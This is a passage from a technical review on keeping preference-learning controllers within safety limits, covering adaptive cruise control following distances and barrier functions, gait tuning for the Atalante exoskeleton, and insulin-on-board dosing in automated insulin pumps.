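Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian Process-Based Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control*, replaced the table with a Gaussian process that takes the distance, the car's own speed and the speed of the car ahead, and predicts the acceleration a particular driver would choose. Each prediction affects the distance and speed used for the next, so errors can build up. The researchers therefore trained the model on its own simulated trips as well as on recorded driving. About a minute of driving data was enough.

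The predicted acceleration then goes through a predictive safety filter, which simulates the next few moments, checks whether the car would stay within a set of safe states, and makes the smallest change to the commands that keeps it there. Four people tried the complete system in a simulator without knowing which controller was driving. They overrode it for 4.9% of the time on average, compared with 12.4% and 33.2% for two standard controllers.

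These figures measure comfort. The filter's protection depends on its definition of safety, which assumes that the car ahead never changes speed, so the follower only has to slow to that speed before the gap closes. With the paper's braking limit of 3 m/s², a follower that is faster by Δv needs a gap of more than Δv²/6. At 30 m/s behind a car doing 28 m/s, that is 0.67 m, and at equal speeds any gap above zero counts as safe.

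The filter recalculates as the car ahead slows, but by then the distance may already be too short. For example, the filter classifies two cars travelling at 30 m/s and 5 m apart as safe, but if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car cannot avoid a collision by braking at 3 m/s². The system could therefore learn to follow closely from a driver who prefers it, and the filter would not intervene until the car ahead braked.

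### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for automated cars. Its rule for following another car makes a harsher assumption, that the car ahead may brake as hard as a car reasonably can, at the worst moment for the car behind.

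Let the follower travel at v and the leader at v_lead. The follower takes a response time ρ to start braking, and in the worst case it accelerates at a throughout that time. It covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b and needs another (v + aρ)²/2b to stop. The leader brakes at b_lead and stops after v_lead²/2b_lead. The follower must start far enough back to stop behind the leader, so the minimum distance is

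d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − v_lead²/2b_lead

or zero if the result is negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough when the follower is never slower than the leader, because the distance between them then shrinks until the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s², and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s, the required following distance is 15.25 + 80.08 − 56.25 = 39.1 m, or a time gap of 1.3 s. With a response time of 1.0 s, it is 31.00 + 85.33 − 56.25 = 60.1 m, or 2.0 s. A preferred gap of 1.5 s is therefore within the envelope if the response time is 0.5 s, but well outside it if the response time is 1.0 s.

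| Response time | Follower brakes at | Leader brakes at | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39.1 m | 1.3 s |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60.1 m | 2.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 20.3 m | 0.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79.1 m | 2.6 s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² | 51.0 m | 1.7 s |

The assumptions therefore determine which preferences the car may follow. A maker who assumes that both cars brake equally well can justify a 0.7 s gap, while one who expects worn tyres on its own car and good ones on the car in front needs 2.6 s. In the last row, both cars brake a third less hard, as they might on a wet road. A reviewer of a minimum gap should ask for the assumed braking and response time before looking at the learning software. A response time of 0.5 s, for example, is only credible if the car brakes without waiting for the driver.

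The minimum time gap also changes with speed. The same assumptions that give 1.3 s at 30 m/s give 1.0 s (15.0 m) at 15 m/s. A table of preferred distances by speed should therefore have a minimum for each speed. A manufacturer that wants a single minimum time gap has to use the one for the highest speed the system allows.

RSS limits a car only if the controller enforces it. In Tian and Shi's *PEDRA*, software learns how much space a driver likes to leave in front, behind and on each side, and keeps the front margin at or above the RSS distance. The controller, however, does not strictly enforce these margins. As the threat grows, it gradually mixes a cautious command into the planner's original one, with emergency braking as a last resort. In simulation on 44 high-risk routes, a profile learned from an assertive driver broke the RSS bounds in 30.3% of frames, and one learned from a cautious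 driver in 7.3%. Other cars cause some of these breaches, but both profiles were tested on the same routes, so much of the difference comes from the learned margins.

Over the full set of 220 routes, even the assertive profile had breaches in fewer frames than the same planner without personalisation (15.5% against 22.9%).

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a minimum distance into a limit on each acceleration command. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the car is inside the envelope and zero at its edge. For a fixed minimum time gap τ, with D as the distance to the car ahead,

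h = D − τv

The distance changes at the rate v_lead − v, and the car's speed changes at its acceleration a, so h changes at the rate v_lead − v − τa. The barrier condition lets h shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero: its rate of change must be at least −γh, where γ is a positive constant. Rearranging gives the highest acceleration the filter will accept:

a ≤ (v_lead − v + γh)/τ

If h starts at or above zero and the car always obeys this limit, h never falls below zero.

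With τ = 1.8 s and γ = 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 30 m/s behind a leader at 28 m/s has a minimum following distance of 54 m. At 60 m, h is 6 m and the acceleration limit is (−2 + 3)/1.8 = 0.56 m/s², so the car may accelerate gently. At 58 m the limit is zero. At 54 m it is −1.11 m/s², so the car must brake.

Many times a second, the software finds the acceleration closest to what the driver would like (the objective) among those that satisfy the barrier condition (the constraint). The learned gap is used only in the objective, and the fixed gap only in the constraint. If the learned gap is 2.2 s, the constraint rarely has any effect. If it drifts down to 1.5 s, the target distance in the objective falls to 45 m, but the constraint still keeps the car 54 m back. Caps on how much the learned gap can change, per step and in total, are still useful, but the minimum distance doesn't depend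 on them.

*A performance-centered design method for adaptive cruise control system* uses one time gap for comfort and another for safety. It also includes limits on acceleration and braking, partly for comfort, in the same calculation. These limits are as strict as the safety barrier, so when the car needs to brake hard, the software could have no command that satisfies both. A designer needs to decide beforehand that safety takes priority over comfort.

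### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the car can brake as hard as the condition requires, and a fixed time gap does not ensure this. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a wet road, 54 m apart, and the leader brakes at 5.3 m/s², but the follower can brake at only 4 m/s². At first the barrier requires almost no braking because the speeds are nearly equal, and a controller designed for comfort applies only what is required. After 2.5 s the required braking exceeds 4 m/s². By then the follower is travelling at 24 m/s and is 43 m behind the leader, which has slowed to 17 m/s. Even if the follower brakes fully from then on, it hits the stopped leader at about 15 km/h.

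The distance was long enough. Full braking from the start would have left the follower with 26 m to spare, and RSS requires only 51 m with a response time of 0.5 s. The fault is that the barrier allowed gentle braking for too long. A designer can prevent this by including braking ability in h, for instance by replacing τv with the RSS distance. The software then needs either an estimate of how slippery the road is or a worst-case value.

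Sensor errors move the edge of the envelope. In the example with τ = 1.8 s, overestimating the distance by 2 m or the leader's speed by 1 m/s raises the permitted acceleration by 0.56 m/s². With either error, the car can settle 2 m closer than its minimum distance. If the maker knows the largest likely error, the filter can subtract it from the measured distance, though this lengthens the gap.

A car that cuts in breaks the assumption that h starts at or above zero. *A performance-centered design method for adaptive cruise control system* assumes that the situation is safe when the driver switches the system on, but another car can change lanes at any time. Suppose one pulls in 30 m ahead at 28 m/s. The barrier immediately requires braking at 7.8 m/s², an emergency stop that could cause a crash behind. Most drivers would ease off and let the gap grow back. The filter needs a separate recovery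 rule that sets how hard to brake and how soon the car must be back inside the envelope.

The guarantee also weakens if the software learns parts of the barrier. Learning τ changes the minimum distance, while learning γ changes only how late the car may brake to keep it. A car at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s has to stop accelerating at a distance of 74 m with γ = 0.5 and 64 m with γ = 1. Braking later requires braking harder, so a car that adapts to its user's preference for late braking could need more braking force than it has.

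*Safe Interactive Motion Planning by Differentiable Optimal Control and Online Preference Learning* (Chavez Armijos, Berntorp and Di Cairano, 2025) reports a test of a barrier of this kind at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. The software learns the preferences of surrounding drivers, rather than those of its own user, so that an automated car can judge how they will react when it merges. The barrier is an ellipse around each vehicle. A polynomial replaces γ, and the software updates its coefficients by comparing the other cars' predicted and actual movements.

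Learning helped in their simulated lane change. With a fixed barrier and no safety margin, the car merged in about 6 s but broke the constraint and forced another car to brake abruptly. Adding a margin made the barrier so conservative that the car never changed lanes. With the two learning versions, the car merged in 14.5 and 16.3 s and stayed outside the ellipses.

But the software's estimates of the coefficients are always uncertain, so the method replaces the strict condition with one that must hold with a chosen probability. The permitted risk was 0.25. Briefly breaking the condition is not a collision, but a one-in-four chance of breaking it is far from what people usually mean by a hard limit. The result also assumes that the other drivers are rational and that the software estimates its own uncertainty correctly.

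The paper describes a larger polynomial as more cautious, but under its inequality a larger polynomial permits a faster approach while the car is inside the envelope, as a larger γ does. An engineer who relied on the description could set a lower bound on the coefficients where an upper bound was needed. A barrier that follows its user's preferences would be safer if both τ and γ stayed fixed and the software learned only the objective.

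### Do drivers speed more or follow closer with cruise control on?

The best-known evidence on speeding is an IIHS study of Boston drivers, *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022). Drivers sped more often with adaptive cruise control on, and adding lane centering, which steers the car within its lane, made almost no difference. The effect was largest on highways with a 55 mph limit, where speeders went a little over 1 mph faster than they did without the system. Using a standard formula rather than crash data, IIHS calculates that this raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, without counting any benefit from longer following distances.

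Varotto, Mons and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*, a Dutch study of everyday driving in four BMWs and a Tesla. Drivers were less likely to speed with the systems on than in manual driving, although the likelihood rose the longer the systems had been on during a trip. The controls may partly explain the disagreement, since the Dutch cars let drivers adopt the detected speed limit as their set speed, while the American cars had a button that changed the speed in steps of 5 mph. The Dutch study also counted speeding only once it was a punishable offence.

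The evidence on following distance is more consistent, and mostly favourable. Varotto and colleagues found fewer gaps under 1 s with the systems on, as did several earlier road studies they review. IIHS (2024) associates adaptive cruise control with longer following distances and less tailgating. One study in the Dutch review, however, found shorter typical gaps with the system on. In another, an observer recorded gaps under 1 s one-seventh as often, but saw more sudden braking and more conflicts with other vehicles.

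These results come from cars that offered a fixed set of following gaps, four in the BMWs and seven in the Tesla. Drivers could not go below the shortest gap without using the pedals. The improvement may not carry over to a car that learns what gap to keep.

A shorter gap is not always more dangerous. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that, on adaptive cruise control, electric cars followed more closely than petrol and diesel cars but had over 85% fewer critical events. It suggests that regenerative braking and smoother power delivery are responsible. If so, a minimum gap that suits one car may be wrong for another with the same software.

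Crash records do not yet show whether the longer following distances prevent deaths or injuries. IIHS (2024) reports that adaptive cruise control on the Nissan Rogue did not reduce insurance claims for damage to other vehicles any further than automatic emergency braking already had. On BMWs and Minis, these claims fell 25% with cruise control and 13% without it. The insurance data don't show whether the system was on at the time of a crash.

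No limit inside the cruise control applies while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Varotto and colleagues found that drivers were more likely to speed when they overrode the system this way. In an earlier study they cite, the share of these events with a gap under 1 s rose from 57% in the ten seconds before the driver took over to 72% in the ten seconds after.

A system like that of Zhao and colleagues learns from these moments. A driver who accelerates to overtake a lorry wants a short gap for only a few seconds, but the software may record this as a lasting preference. One driver in the study by Wang and colleagues pressed the accelerator because other cars might otherwise cut in, a reason that applies only in some traffic. The learning software should discard corrections made while overtaking or speeding. The fixed minimum should apply again as soon as the driver releases the pedal,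 with a recovery rule like the one for cut-ins.

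## Bounding force and movement in rehabilitation exoskeletons

Unlike a driver, who can press a pedal to follow more closely, someone strapped into a walking exoskeleton has no such control over step width or the tilt of the pelvis, and may not know which of them is making a gait (a walking pattern) uncomfortable. The researchers who worked with the Atalante exoskeleton therefore built their software around an easier question, which was whether each gait was better or worse than the last one.

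### From comparisons to a gait

Tucker and colleagues named their method CoSpar. It gives every available gait a utility, a number for how much the user likes it. Nobody can measure utility directly, so the software estimates it with a Gaussian process, on the assumption that similar gaits have similar utilities. If f(a) and f(b) are the utilities of two gaits, the model puts the chance that the user prefers a at

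Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 σ))

where σ represents how inconsistent the user's answers are, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Two equally good gaits give 50%. If a is better by √2 σ, the chance is 84%.

Each trial then has four steps:

1. The software draws one possible set of utilities at random from its current estimates.
2. The exoskeleton walks with the gait that scores highest in that draw.
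3. The user compares this gait with the previous one, or reports no preference, and may also ask for a change such as a longer step.
4. The software updates its estimates.

With this random draw, known as Thompson sampling, the system can try gaits early on even when it is unsure whether the user will like them. As the user gives more answers, the draws become more similar and the trials concentrate on gaits the user likes.

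Because the formula contains only differences in utility, comparisons alone can't establish that any gait is acceptable. The method also doesn't limit how much the gait can change between trials. Users can ask for a step that is 1 or 2 cm longer or shorter (10 or 20% of the range), but the next draw can change step length by up to 10 cm. This was tolerable because each trial was a separate walk, which the user ended. A device that changed its gait mid-walk would need to limit the size of each change.

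CoSpar updates its estimate for every gait after every answer, which becomes impractical as parameters are added. Six parameters with ten values each give a million gaits. LineCoSpar, the method in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, draws a random line through the gait the user currently seems to like best. It considers only the points on that line and the gaits the user has already tried or suggested. If each line has ten points, LineCoSpar considers at most 68 gaits in the thirtieth trial.

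Both methods look for one favourite gait. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) aims to map everything a user likes and dislikes, which means trying some bad gaits too. Users therefore also rated each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant they felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. The software sets a utility threshold for that rating and calls everything above it the region of interest. In each trial, it takes a random sample of gaits, discards those it predicts are outside the region, and picks the one whose rating should add the most information.

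### What the Atalante experiments found

| Method | Participants | Gait parameters | Trials per person | Check on the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 able-bodied | Step length | 20 | All 3 blind rankings matched |
| LineCoSpar | 6 able-bodied | 6 | 30 | 20 of 24 comparisons matched |
| ROIAL | 3 able-bodied | 4 | 30, plus 10 to check | Most ratings within one category |
| ROIAL, then LineCoSpar | 2 with complete paraplegia | 3 | 30 and 40 | Both rated their final gait "good" |

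In the CoSpar check, each person walked with the three step lengths that the model rated best, average and worst, and ranked them without knowing the model's ratings. A random ranking would match the model's one time in six. The three lengths were meant to differ clearly, so the result shows that the software found roughly the right region, not the exact favourite. One participant also tuned step length together with step duration and then with step width, and those rankings were consistent too.

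In the LineCoSpar check, six people each compared their predicted favourite gait with four random ones, so guessing would have matched about 12 of the 24 answers. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, and a fifth did so three times out of four. The sixth preferred the random gait in three of the four comparisons after completing the same 30 trials as everyone else, so finishing the learning procedure does not show that it worked for a particular user.

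Those six people's predicted favourites had step lengths from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, nearly the full permitted range of 8 to 18 cm. The tallest person had the shortest step. Some users might have preferred steps outside that range, so the ends of the range need as much testing as the middle.

Tucker (2023), in *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*, tested the method with two people with complete motor paraplegia from chest-level spinal cord injuries (T5 and T10). One had over 300 hours of experience with Atalante and the other fewer than 30. They tuned step length, steps per minute and the forward or backward shift of the body's centre of mass. On the first day, 15 trials with ROIAL roughly mapped their preferences. On the second, LineCoSpar refined the result over 15 trials for one and 25 for the other. Their final gaits had steps of about 11 and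 13 cm at 74 and 80 steps a minute, giving speeds of 0.14 and 0.17 m/s. Each person checked the final gait only once, with no other gait for comparison, so a rating of "good" is weak evidence that the software found their favourite gait.

*User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion* (Li, 2026) also describes teaching Atalante to turn on the spot. After 100 trials with one non-disabled user, the software selected a turn of 20° with steps of 0.90 and 0.875 s. An expert who tuned the machine by hand for about two months chose 22.5°, with steps of 0.92 and 0.86 s. The two turns felt comparable, but other settings differed more. The software set the lift of each foot to 5 cm, while the expert set both to zero. The expert also moved the centre of mass by −80 mm, which was outside the software's range because that range ended at −20 mm.

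### Is the region of interest a safety limit?

ROIAL keeps a gait in the region of interest if

estimated utility + λ × uncertainty > threshold

where the uncertainty is one standard deviation and the designer chooses λ. A positive λ gives uncertain gaits the benefit of the doubt, and a negative one excludes them. With people, Li and colleagues used λ = 0.45. Since the method treats the uncertainty as normally distributed, the rule can be restated as a probability: the software may try any gait unless the chance that the user will find it very bad is above 67%.

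| λ | Highest accepted chance of a "very bad" gait |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 67% |
| −0.45 | 33% |
| −2.33 | 1% |
| −3.09 | 0.1% |

The researchers call the rule optimistic, in contrast to safe exploration methods, which try only what they can already show to be acceptable. They argue that such methods are too conservative when an occasional bad gait does no great harm. That is reasonable for healthy volunteers who can stop at any moment, but caution seems to have had little downside. In simulation, λ = −0.45 led to fewer bad gaits than no restriction and predicted preferences about as well.

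The human trials also don't show how accurate the boundary is. In the ten checking trials, the researchers avoided gaits that the software predicted to be very bad, so they couldn't measure how often those predictions were right. Most of the other predictions were within one category of the user's rating, but "bad" and "very bad" are only one category apart. By then, the software had tried fewer than 2% of the 1,750 available gaits.

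A stricter λ would not turn the region into a safety limit, because the probability describes a rating, not an injury. A gait can feel good while a strap slowly damages the skin. The two users with paraplegia could report feeling unbalanced or being jolted, but probably not a rubbing cuff or an overloaded knee, because a complete spinal cord injury usually removes most feeling below it. The researchers didn't rely on ratings to prevent pressure sores. They had both users take a five-minute break every 20 minutes, a simple hard limit that works whether or not the wearer feels anything.

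The region of interest is therefore a comfort limit. It can spare users some unpleasant trials, but it has to stay within other limits that don't depend on user feedback.

Li applies the same idea to a safety filter in Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, tested on a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. The user watched the robot, stated preferences and labelled some behaviour unsafe, and the software used this feedback to tune four parameters of a control barrier function. Li treated unsafe behaviour as undesirable rather than catastrophic, reasoning that the filter always gives some protection. A setting calculated for the worst case was safe but left the robot stuck, while the learned setting got it through with what Li calls minor safety violations.

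One of the four parameters, α, works like γ in the cruise control barrier, so a higher value permits a faster approach to the edge of the envelope. The preferred value was 3 after the simulated trials, 4 after the indoor trials and 5, the highest the designers allowed, after the outdoor trials. The surroundings also changed between stages, so the increase doesn't prove that preferences caused the drift, but it shows why a user's preferences should not tune the safety filter of a wearable machine, where a minor violation could mean a fall.

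### What keeps the search within bounds

In the Atalante experiments, the main protection was the gait library, because the learning software only picks from walking patterns that engineers have computed in advance. Engineers compute each pattern by solving an optimisation problem with constraints. One constraint keeps the walking stable by requiring the motion to return to its planned cycle after each foot strikes the ground. The others are physical, such as step length and foot height, and a designer can add joint range, joint speed and motor torque. The library used for the two users with paraplegia was already certified for clinical use in Europe.

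A gait library limits walking speed without a separate rule. For the able-bodied participants, the longest step was 18 cm and the shortest step duration was 0.85 s, so no combination could exceed 0.21 m/s. If the software starts to generate its own gaits, which Tucker and colleagues suggest as a later extension, designers will have to limit speed another way.

But a library limits planned movement, not force. The further a joint is from its planned angle, the harder the motor pushes:

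torque = k × (planned angle − actual angle) + c × (planned speed − actual speed)

Suppose, with an invented stiffness k of 400 newton metres (N·m) per radian, that a muscle spasm holds the knee 10° behind its planned angle. The first term alone gives 70 N·m. At 20° behind it gives 140 N·m, although the gait hasn't changed. The planned angles can also depart from the library, because Atalante corrects them as the person walks. The fixed layer therefore needs limits on the final commands and on measured movement:

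- Joint range should reflect how far this patient's joint can move, as a clinician measures it. Many patients have stiff joints that don't reach the normal range. A mechanical stop still works if the software fails.
- Joint speed matters because spastic muscles resist more when something stretches them quickly. A gait that is safe at a slow pace can provoke a spasm at a faster one.
- A torque limit caps the force when the leg resists, whatever the planned gait.

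Limiting torque doesn't by itself limit the pressure on the skin. Schäfer and colleagues limited a hip exoskeleton to 12 N·m. At that torque, a thigh strap 30 cm below the hip with 80 cm² of contact would push with 40 N, a pressure of 5 kPa. If the strap twisted until only a quarter of that area carried the load, the pressure would rise to 20 kPa at the same torque. If the exoskeleton's joint doesn't line up with the wearer's, the frame can also twist or drag the leg in directions that can't be detected from the motor torque. Sensors in the straps could detect some of these problems, and skin checks after each session catch some of the rest.

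An exoskeleton cannot always respond to a breached limit by switching off its motors. When the motors are holding up a person with paralysed legs, cutting the torque at the knee would make the person fall. The safe response might be to finish the step and stand still, or to lower the person into a chair. The designer has to choose the response for each phase of the gait.

### What standards and regulators require

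The main international standard for these machines is IEC 80601-2-78, which covers medical robots that physically interact with a patient to support or restore movement. The current text, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2024), combines the 2019 edition with an amendment. It sets requirements for mechanical hazards, control accuracy, hazardous outputs and alarms, and distinguishes several kinds of stop. For example, someone has to restart the machine after an emergency stop, while a protective stop can allow an automatic restart. An emergency stop does not necessarily cut all power, which is relevant to the problem of the standing patient. The standard also relies on ISO 14971, the general standard for medical device risk management, which requires makers to identify each hazard and justify the remaining risk. A second edition, listed in ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*, is in draft.

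Exoskeletons that aren't medical devices, such as one sold to make hiking easier, come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. It addresses physical contact between people and robots but excludes medical uses, so a maker who moves a product from leisure to rehabilitation can't simply carry over its force limits to patients, who may have fragile bones and little sensation. A revision described in ISO's *Robotics* is to replace the 2014 edition, and ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025.

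In the United States, FDA (2015) placed powered leg exoskeletons in class II, the middle category of risk, and attached special controls that every maker must meet. eCFR's *Title 21* still listed the section in July 2026. The text published by FindLaw requires:

- bench tests showing that the device withstands the forces it will meet in use, including after long wear;
- simulated use under worst-case conditions, to test its commands and safeguards;
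- checks on any manual override and on the accuracy of the safeguards;
- clinical testing that records adverse events and establishes how much supervision users need;
- training for the clinician, the user and a companion;
- instructions that explain every program, mode and safety feature.

None of these controls sets a maximum force, torque or speed, so the maker has to propose limits and defend them to the FDA. For a device with learned settings, worst-case testing should account for every combination of settings the learning software can reach, not only the factory settings and a few users' favourites. The maker also has to explain every mode, which is hard if a mode can change after the manual is printed.

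### Recorded injuries

The best pooled figures on injuries date from 2016, when Miller, Zimmermann and Herbert combined 14 studies of 111 people with spinal cord injuries who trained in powered exoskeletons. They reported falls in 4.4% and bone fractures in 3.4%. All the falls happened in a first-generation device while the person was tethered, and none caused an injury. The fracture figure is based on only a handful of cases, but it is high enough to matter. Bones weaken after a spinal cord injury, so a force that would only bruise someone else can break them, and the person may not feel the break.

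Individual devices have better records. Innolitics' *K171909* (2017), a summary of the FDA file on an exoskeleton from the Japanese company Cyberdyne, lists mild skin redness from the electrodes and no serious events connected with the device. It also lists who may not use the exoskeleton, including people with pressure sores, unhealed fractures, severely limited joint movement or a weight above 100 kg. These exclusions are sensible, but a low injury rate then applies only to a selected group, and the maker can't assume it will hold for other users.

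According to Innolitics' *K232077* (2023), the FDA cleared an exoskeleton from Wandercraft, the maker of Atalante, only for rehabilitation in clinical settings. The clearance covers adults with one-sided paralysis after a stroke or with spinal cord injuries from T5 down to L5 in the lower back. In a clinic, a therapist can inspect the skin, tighten a strap and stop the session. Software that learns at home would need to replace those checks, especially for users without sensation.

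### Comfort against therapy

A comfortable gait that causes no injury can still be the wrong one for rehabilitation. Patients tend to work less when a robot does more, and after a stroke or a partial spinal cord injury, that work is much of the treatment. Tucker and colleagues found that the energy their participants used did not predict which gait they preferred, because Atalante doesn't require its wearer to make any effort. Software that tunes such a machine for comfort does nothing to ensure that the patient does any work.

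How much this matters depends on what the device is for. The IEC defines rehabilitation as improving a patient's movement and compensation as supporting or replacing a lost body function. An effortless gait could delay recovery for someone relearning to walk, but there may be no conflict for someone with complete paraplegia who wants to walk across a room, because for them it is compensation.

Therapists have long dealt with this by helping only when the patient needs it, and assist-as-needed control gives a robot the same rule. In a simple version, the software updates its assistance A after each step:

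next A = r × A + g × error

The error is how far the leg was from its planned path, and g determines how strongly the robot responds to it. The retention factor r is slightly less than 1, so assistance fades unless further errors sustain it. With r = 0.9, assistance of 20 N·m falls to 7 N·m after ten accurate steps. With r = 1, it would stay at 20 N·m even if the patient no longer needed it.

Wolbrecht and colleagues tested this idea in 2008 with a robotic arm support for people who had had a stroke. Patients let the robot take over the work when the fading term was left out, and did more themselves when it was included. A trial by Hornby and colleagues, published the same year, suggests that patients' own effort affects recovery. They gave 48 people with long-standing strokes 12 sessions on a treadmill, with either a robot that guided both legs or a therapist who helped only as needed. The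 therapist's group gained more walking speed. The groups also differed in other ways, so the trial can't show that effort alone made the difference.

Good evidence also supports robots that do much of the work of walking. A Cochrane review led by Mehrholz found that people who combined robot-assisted gait training with physiotherapy after a stroke were more likely to walk independently than people who trained without such devices. Those who benefited most were in the first three months after their stroke or could not yet walk. A patient who can't take a step unaided gets little practice from a machine that assists only after the patient starts a step. The evidence favours reducing assistance as the patient improves over starting with as little as possible.

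Under assist-as-needed control, a patient who stops trying makes larger errors and so gets more help. Fading the assistance reduces the temptation to coast but doesn't remove it. Fading also leaves some error uncorrected, because with no error the assistance would fade to nothing. With r = 0.9 and g = 0.5 N·m per degree, a patient who needs a steady 10 N·m must stay 2° off the planned path to get it. If 2° is enough to catch a toe on the floor, the machine needs a minimum level of support that doesn't fade.

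Adding a layer that learns the user's comfort preferences could undo the benefit of assist-as-needed control. In the University of Michigan's ankle exoskeleton trial, experienced wearers wanted much more assistance than beginners, so a device that followed users' preferences would tend to add help as assist-as-needed control reduced it. Letting those preferences change r or g would have the same effect but be harder to notice. The clinician should set r and g, along with a cap on total assistance that falls as the patient recovers. The user can still adjust the timing of the push, as in the trial by Schäfer and colleagues.

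Li offers a way to make the trade-off explicit. When a user and a technician want different things, the software collects preferences on each objective separately and searches for gaits that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Li gives the example of a user's comfort against energy use and the exoskeleton's long-term function, and tests the method in simulations, including one of an exoskeleton. If the patient judged comfort and a therapist judged effort, the same method could show how much therapy the patient would lose with a more comfortable gait. Nobody has yet shown that patients recover better when a clinic chooses gaits this way.

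## Bounding the dose in insulin pumps

An exoskeleton that pushes too hard can push less at the next step, but an insulin pump that has given too much insulin can only stop giving more. The insulin already under the skin keeps lowering glucose for hours, so the pump's limits have to apply before each dose, using a sensor reading and an estimate of how much earlier doses will still lower glucose.

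### One five-minute cycle

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin in two forms. Basal insulin is the steady background supply that they need even without eating. A bolus is a larger, single dose for a meal or a high reading. The Omnipod 5 automates the basal part in a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. A sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and sends the reading to the pump.
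2. The software predicts future glucose from recent readings and insulin on board.
3. It compares possible doses and picks the one that should bring glucose closest to the target without straying too far from the usual basal dose.
4. It trims that dose to its limits, delivers it and adds it to insulin on board.

Systems differ in how far ahead they predict glucose. A July 2026 comparison chart from ADCES, a US association of diabetes educators, lists 60 minutes for the Omnipod 5, 30 minutes for Tandem's Control-IQ and six hours for a newer pump called twiist. In all three, insulin that is still working lowers the predicted glucose level, which reduces the next dose.

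Overdose is the danger that develops fastest. *The 'Designer' Artificial Pancreas* explains that even rapid-acting insulin starts later and lasts longer than the insulin a healthy pancreas releases. Glucose under the skin also lags behind glucose in the blood, so by the time the sensor shows a fall, much of the dose that caused it may not have acted yet. A British hospital guideline, *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, warns against treating low glucose just by suspending the pump, because that works too slowly. The person needs sugar, but may not take it if they are asleep or confused.

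Too little insulin is also dangerous, but the harm usually takes hours to develop. Without insulin, the body burns fat and makes acids called ketones, which can build up to a life-threatening level (ketoacidosis). FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the first version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm covers 240 people over three months. Three had severe low blood sugar, which the investigators did not attribute to the automation in any of the cases, and one had ketoacidosis after a suspected failure at the site where insulin enters the body. A pump therefore needs a minimum dose as well as a maximum, though the maximum has to take effect sooner.

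The Omnipod 5's bolus calculator limits increases more tightly than decreases. It can raise a suggested bolus by up to 30% when glucose is rising, according to Forlenza and colleagues, and reduce it to zero when glucose is falling.

### Subtracting insulin on board

When a user asks for a bolus to correct a high reading, the pump calculates how much insulin would bring glucose down to the target, then subtracts any insulin still active from earlier doses. Suppose glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110 mg/dL, and one unit lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL (the correction factor). Before subtracting active insulin, the dose is (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units.

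The same person took 4 units 1.5 hours ago. If insulin acts for four hours and declines linearly, the fraction left is 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625, or 2.5 units. The pump subtracts this from the 2.8-unit dose and gives 0.3 units. If the user has set the duration to only two hours, the pump subtracts 4 × (1 − 1.5/2) = 1.0 unit and gives 1.8.

| Duration set in the pump | Insulin on board | New dose | Insulin really active | Where glucose ends up |
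|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.5 units | 0.3 units | 2.8 units | 110 mg/dL |
| 2 hours | 1.0 unit | 1.8 units | 4.3 units | 35 mg/dL |

The last two columns assume that insulin actually lasts four hours in this person and that no food is still being digested. A glucose level of 35 mg/dL can cause a seizure or unconsciousness. Automation would reduce the drop in glucose by cutting basal insulin, but only slowly. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the pump would have to stop for an hour and a half to offset the extra 1.5 units, and the pause would take as long to affect glucose as the extra insulin does.

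Insulin's effect is small at first, peaks after an hour or more and then tails off, so an estimate that assumes a linear decline is wrong early in the curve even when the total duration is right.

Makers and clinics sometimes treat the assumed duration of insulin action as a setting to adjust rather than a fixed fact about the user's body. Forlenza and colleagues describe the Omnipod 5's duration setting as adjustable, but it affects only the boluses that users request, so a wrong value cannot directly affect the automated doses. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, suggests in a leaflet that users lower the number of hours if they want the pump to subtract less from a bolus for insulin that is still active. In Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, the setting also changes the automated doses, and ADCES lists two hours as the most aggressive choice.

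In these pumps, the duration setting has become a control for dose strength, so its name is misleading. A clinician who picks two hours usually knows that insulin lasts longer, and relies on the automation to cut basal delivery if glucose drops. This can work, but a user who reads the label literally can't tell that a smaller number means more insulin. A fixed duration and a separate, bounded control for strength would be clearer.

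### How the Omnipod 5 relearns basal insulin

The Omnipod 5 learns a setting called the Adaptive Rate. Insulet's *The Omnipod 5 algorithm* explains that the software adds up all the insulin a person receives in a day, from both automation and boluses, and assumes that half is basal. Someone who uses 50 units a day gets an Adaptive Rate of 25 units a day, or about 1.04 an hour. When the software predicts high glucose, it can deliver up to four times that rate, which for this person is 4.2 units an hour or 0.35 units per cycle.

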